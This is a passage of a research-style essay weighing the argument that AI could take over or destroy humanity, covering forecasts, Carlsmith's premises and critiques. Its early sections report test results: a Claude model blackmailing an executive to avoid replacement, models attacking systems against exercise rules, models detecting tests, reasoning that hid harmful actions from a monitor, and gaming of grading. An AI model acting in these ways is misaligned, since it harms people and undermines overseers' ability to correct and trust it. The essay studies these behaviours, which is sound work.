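The zero for Opus 5.5 is more reassuring than the zero for GPT-5.5. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged the attack out of bounds or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it did not expect the attack to work. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might attack more often. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because most of its runs ended early when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

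The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5 but were also much more likely to raise the possibility that the exercise was a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising a test.

### What a model thinks is real

A test can understate the danger if the model suspects that researchers are judging its conduct, because it may then behave better than it otherwise would. A test can also overstate the danger, because a model may behave worse if it suspects that the people it would harm do not exist.

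Lynch and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55 percent of the time when it said it thought the situation was real, and 6.5 percent of the time when it said it thought it was in a test. The model's stated belief may not have caused the difference, but the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that it blackmailed the executive only because it knew nothing was at stake.

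In the hacking exercises, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its 32 percent attack rate may therefore be a poor guide to what it would do on the real internet, though the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

Harmful behaviour still matters when a model says that nothing is real. Mythos 5 said this about a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that models appeared to think they were in a simulation in 0.76 percent of the company's internal use, where the work was real. That would be 7,600 cases in a million tasks. If a model is willing to harm people it thinks are imaginary, people's safety depends on how well it can tell whether they are real.

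### From one task to a lasting aim

A model can harm someone during a task without wanting to disempower humanity. In these tests, researchers supplied most of the goals, such as winning a crisis or retrieving a piece of data. Blackmail to avoid replacement comes closer to an AI protecting itself for its own reasons, but even there the model was responding to a threat that researchers had created.

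If a model had a lasting aim of its own, we would expect to see signs of it in unrelated tasks. It might sometimes do a task worse to gain power the task did not require, and its preferences should stay the same when its role or the wording changes. Jensen and colleagues apply a similar standard to nuclear decisions, attributing a pattern to a model only if it holds when they change things that should not affect the answer. Much of what they observed does not meet that standard, since a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 percent of the escalation prompts.

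Mythos 5's attacks were much more consistent, but the aim it pursued throughout was its assigned task. This is weak evidence for the first premise, that an AI's aims conflict with people's in a lasting way. It is better evidence for the sixth, that nothing the AI values would make it spare people, because it shows that a model's concern for people can be too weak to stop it from finishing a job. A much more capable system with the same weakness and an open-ended task might cause far more harm.

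But a model that disregards one software maintainer would not necessarily disregard billions of people. The models in Payne's games were much less willing to start an all-out nuclear war than to use tactical weapons. King's College London quotes Payne as saying that the models showed restraint about unrestricted nuclear war, though not the "visceral taboo" that people have had since 1945. Still, a model deliberately chose all-out war once in 21 games, which is too often, and it is unclear whether the models would be more or less careful if real lives were at stake.

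Records of what models have done outside deliberately staged tests could provide evidence. Anthropic investigated four other incidents in which Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The company used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, and found no others as serious as those four. This is fairly reassuring, but a model's account of what it is doing can mislead a monitor. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's usual monitor would probably have missed one of the four incidents because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

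## How far the argument is speculation

No self-sufficient AI exists, and tests of today's models give only limited evidence about what one would want. Critics therefore often dismiss the argument as speculative, but they use the word for at least four different complaints. Some mean that no observation could refute the argument. Others mean that it persuades people with vivid stories, that it has too many steps to be likely, or that governments should not act on guesses about unprecedented events. A good answer to one complaint may not answer the others.

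### Whether any observation could refute it

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and have been told by critics that this will destroy the world. They argue that a theory about how training shapes an AI's aims should also predict something about the systems we already have, because nobody can check a theory that only makes predictions about future superintelligence. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from a hostile superintelligence.

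Barnett and colleagues' main example is how Yudkowsky and Soares treat good behaviour. Millions of people use AI models every day, often in situations unlike anything in the models' training, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers trained the models to seem friendly, so friendliness is very weak evidence about their aims. Barnett and colleagues reply that you could discredit anyone this way. A co-worker who brings in home-made cookies might be planning to poison everybody, but it would be silly to think so without specific evidence.

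Barnett and colleagues think the book treats bad behaviour just as loosely. Its online appendix lists cases such as blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler", and presents them as what we should expect from AI systems with alien drives. Barnett and colleagues argue that the cases fit human-like drives better, because people also blackmail and cheat, and Hitler was a person.

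That is a good objection to the word "alien", but an AI with human-like ambitions could still be dangerous if it no longer needed people. The comparison with the colleague is also weaker than it looks, because nobody trained the colleague to hand out cookies, and we know a lot about what people are like.

The complaint does succeed against using the idea of the treacherous turn to dismiss good behaviour altogether. If bad behaviour is evidence of a hidden aim, good behaviour must be at least slight evidence against one. Suppose a model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and a test programme would expose a misaligned model 20 percent of the time and never wrongly flag an aligned one. A clean record then lowers the chance that the model is misaligned from 50 percent to about 44 percent. If the programme would expose a misaligned model only 2 percent of the time, the chance would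 fall to 49.5 percent. So the record of today's models is reassuring to the extent that they would be bad at hiding their aims, and it will become less reassuring if they get better at it.

Some defenders of the argument reply that we can only test a theory against a rival. They say that people who expected powerful AI agents made risky predictions compared with people who thought such systems were a century away. But someone who expects the same agents and a good outcome makes the same predictions until near the end, so the optimist's view is just as hard to refute. This is a fair reply to optimists of that kind, though it doesn't justify a theory that would fit any behaviour.

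In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) avoids much of the problem by breaking a similar argument into premises and giving them a deadline of 2070. He chose that date partly because many readers should live to see whether the claims come true.

### The pull of a good story

Barnett and colleagues also complain that the book argues mostly by storytelling. Nearly every chapter opens with a parable or consists entirely of one, and one of the book's three parts is entirely about the fictional AI Sable.

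Adding details to a story makes it less likely but can make it easier to believe. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The second group gave higher probabilities, which can't be right, because the second outcome can't happen without the first. A scenario that runs from an AI's development to human extinction contains many such details, and each one can lead readers to make the same mistake.

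Carlsmith feels this doubt about his own work. He says the picture he describes strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future generally turn out to be wrong. He also notes that he discusses it mostly with friends and colleagues, who are much more worried about AI than most people.

An outcome can be likely even if every detailed story about it is unlikely. Nobody can predict every move in a game between a chess grandmaster and a beginner, but it's easy to predict that the grandmaster will win. Yudkowsky and Soares defend their story in roughly this way. We can predict the chess result because we know that the grandmaster wants to win and is much the better player. Whether an AI would have a comparable goal and advantage is in dispute. A story can help people understand how the premises fit together, but they have to judge the premises separately.

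### Multiplying the steps

The conclusion of a long argument is often doubtful even when every step is convincing. For example, if six independent premises each have an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is only about 26 percent.

The usual reply is that the premises are not independent. If they were either all true or all false, the chance that all are true would be 80 percent. A weaker link also makes a large difference. If the first premise has an 80 percent chance and each later one has a 95 percent chance given those before it, the chance that all are true is 62 percent.

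Links between premises can also lower the combined probability, since the premises about the AI's capability and people's power to resist it make each other less likely. If six premises each have an 80 percent probability, the probability that all six are true could even be zero.

Several routes may also lead to the same end. If two independent routes each have a 26 percent chance of leading there, the chance that at least one does is 46 percent. If the routes share their first three steps and differ only in the last three, the chance is 39 percent. Routes that end in mass death for other reasons, such as misuse or the side effects of an AI's industry, add to the overall danger from AI but not to the chance that an AI would kill people to stop them resisting.

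#### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith tries to allow for links between the premises by estimating each one on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. In 2023 Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, about the same premises. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports the results.

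| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, April 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|
| People can build and afford very capable AI that plans and understands power | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
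| This ends in the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 5% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, so his conclusion could be true even if nobody died. His first five premises imply a 5.4 percent chance of disempowerment. If a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction, as Greenblatt guesses, the chance of extinction by this route would be a little over 1 percent.

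The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and gave the others much lower ones. They thought it fairly likely that people would build dangerous systems, but very unlikely that the damage would grow until nearly everyone was disempowered. Their written arguments did little to persuade Carlsmith, though he says their lower estimates made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view.

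Their overall estimate was about five times the product of their separate answers. Part of the gap may come from the calculation, because multiplying the median answers to six questions doesn't give the median overall estimate. The gap also fits a bias that Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". People struggle to imagine that all the earlier premises have come true, and they hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra step lowers the total. Carlsmith takes the bias seriously but points out that skipping the steps can hide how many things have to go wrong.

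By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. The estimate is a product of six probabilities, so modest changes in a few of them can double it. If AI's progress since 2021 has made his first two premises certain, and the probabilities of the other four haven't changed, the result is almost 10 percent.

In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland makes a different complaint. Carlsmith asks what would have to happen for catastrophe to occur, but he could have asked what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe was extremely unlikely, which might also need many steps. Similarly, a commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* observed that a 5 percent chance of disaster means 95 percent confidence that there won't be one, which seemed to the commenter like a lot.

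#### Asking how people might survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question round in this way. They describe four ways in which humanity could survive:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that prevent it from destroying people.
- People can reliably detect and disable any AI that means to destroy them.

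Humanity is destroyed only if all four ways of surviving fail. If each has a 50 percent chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. If each has a 10 percent chance, it is 66 percent, and if each has a 90 percent chance, it is 0.01 percent. Cappelen and colleagues think 90 percent each is too optimistic, and conclude that the risk is at least 5 percent. Even someone who is 80 percent sure that AI will never become extremely powerful would have to put the risk above 5 percent unless they were at least 75 percent sure that humanity would survive if it did.

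This is a good answer to people who treat survival as the default and think only pessimists have to defend their view. Optimists are also making predictions about the future, usually less detailed ones, which may be just as speculative.

But the 5 percent covers more than the chance that AI will kill everyone. Cappelen and colleagues also count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction, and they include misuse of AI. They look ahead a few thousand years, and a risk of one in ten thousand each year adds up to about 26 percent over 3,000 years.

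Dung points out that Cappelen and colleagues may have missed ways to survive. For example, many powerful AI systems might hold each other in check even if people controlled none of them. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a possible fifth story and agree that their method gives an upper limit on the risk, though they doubt the overestimate is large. But a fifth story with a 50 percent chance would cut the 6 percent figure to 3 percent, below their threshold.

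Dung suggests using both methods. Carlsmith's gives a lower limit on the risk of disaster because it leaves out other routes to disaster, and *AI Survival Stories* gives an upper limit because it leaves out other routes to safety. If the lower limit were above the upper one, something would be wrong with the estimates. This is a sensible check, but the limits are only as reliable as the guesses behind them. Carlsmith and the superforecasters used the same method and reached very different estimates.

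### Capability, takeover and extinction

People often cite a forecast about one of these as if it were about another. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts sharply in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI development substantially. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts cover what AI will be able to do, not what it would want. Cotra makes a separate forecast about self-sufficient AI, which she thinks is more likely than not within ten years.

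Christiano spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto the same month and, according to Forbes Australia, said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that models trained to get high scores are learning to game the grading. He was forecasting takeover rather than extinction, and his 2023 figures implied that only about half of takeovers would kill most people.

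In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, AI experts and superforecasters estimated the risks of mass death and extinction and spent months trying to persuade each other. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) calls the tournament the most elaborate and best-run exercise of its kind. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent.

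The experts also disagreed widely with one another, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. Few people changed their minds. One participant, commenting on *Superforecasting the premises*, said their group hardly argued.

| Forecaster | Date | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---:|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | 35–65% |
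| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover within three years | "high risk" |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | The same | 2.13% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | The same | 0.38% |

Both groups in the tournament thought mass death was several times as likely as extinction, which fits the RAND team's view that killing everyone would be extremely hard.

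The institute tried again in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of discussion between 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried about the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor report that much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that went well beyond AI. More discussion of AI alone may therefore not resolve the disagreement.

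In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic warned publicly that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that they acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of this in the next decade. That is a very weak claim, since a chance of one in a billion is also non-zero. One of the researchers, Jacob Coxon, made a stronger claim, writing that no other human activity was as dangerous.

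Axios also collects estimates of "p(doom)", the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The highest is 99.99 percent, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a "catastrophic outcome", which need not be extinction, at 10 to 25 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said 10 to 20 percent, but adds that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

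In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers a survey question about existential catastrophe from AI, and almost all of them named loss of control as the most likely cause. Their answers shouldn't count as 241 more independent opinions, because the models were trained on much the same human writing.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

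Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to governments using these forecasts, though not to people making them. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they can examine, and that a number doesn't provide one.

No past event is much like extinction by AI, so we can't estimate its risk the way an insurer estimates the risk of a car crash, from past crashes. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* points out that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low figure, but that figure would only describe today's technology. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid nobody has seen because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but there is no comparable theory of AI. Estimates of the risk from AI therefore rest on personal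 judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't tell whose judgement to trust.

They illustrate this with two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1 percent. You would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure of telling from their scores which is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Someone who greatly exaggerates very rare dangers could therefore have an excellent forecasting record.

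The example matters most if the true risk is tiny. If two forecasters disagreed about whether a type of event had a 3 or a 30 percent chance, observing a hundred such events would normally settle it. The more serious problem is that there are no comparable events for AI takeover.

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stating beliefs as probabilities lets us see who predicts AI progress well, and that the numbers can be used alongside scenarios and other tools. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects. But being good at predicting benchmark scores is limited evidence that someone can predict an AI takeover.

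A better reply is that governments can't avoid judging the risk. Leaving AI unregulated makes sense only if the risk is low enough, which is also a guess. One reader noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is hard to reconcile with their doubts about everyone else's estimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. The reader added that the policies should also help if the risk is high, which is a harder test to pass. Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against treating 10 percent as a measured figure in a cost-benefit calculation, but they don't show that the danger is small enough to ignore.

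### What would count as evidence

Some parts of the argument are open to testing now, and a few people have said what would change their minds.

- If a model regularly did unrelated tasks worse in order to gain power, that would support the premise that AI's aims conflict with people's. Barnett and colleagues ask for evidence from existing models, and Yudkowsky and Soares cite some, so both sides accept this kind of test in principle. They disagree about which behaviour counts, and Barnett and colleagues don't say how much of it would persuade them.
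- Progress in automating AI research bears on how soon dangerous systems could arrive. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) gave as a reason for calm that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing such research. The AI Futures Project now estimates that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, so that reason has gone.
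- Rapid growth in general-purpose humanoid robots would, as Lee accepts, count against his view that AI will need people for decades.
- Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI can resist control only some of the time, so developers can find problems and fix them. If the same problems kept coming back in stronger models, this would count against them. Yudkowsky and Soares don't accept success as an equally good test, because they think methods that work on a weak system may fail the first time a system is able to kill everyone.
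- Better ways of finding hidden aims would make good behaviour more informative. Researchers could train a model to conceal an aim, then see whether colleagues who don't know the aim can find it. Cappelen and colleagues see such tools as part of one way to survive, but expect all of them to be fallible.

Carlsmith says he would be much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that any of his premises was false.

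Waiting will test the shorter-term forecasts, but only weakly. Suppose you think two forecasts are equally likely to be right, one giving a 30 percent chance of takeover within three years and the other a 1 percent chance. If three years pass without a takeover, you should still give the 30 percent forecast a 41 percent chance of having been right.
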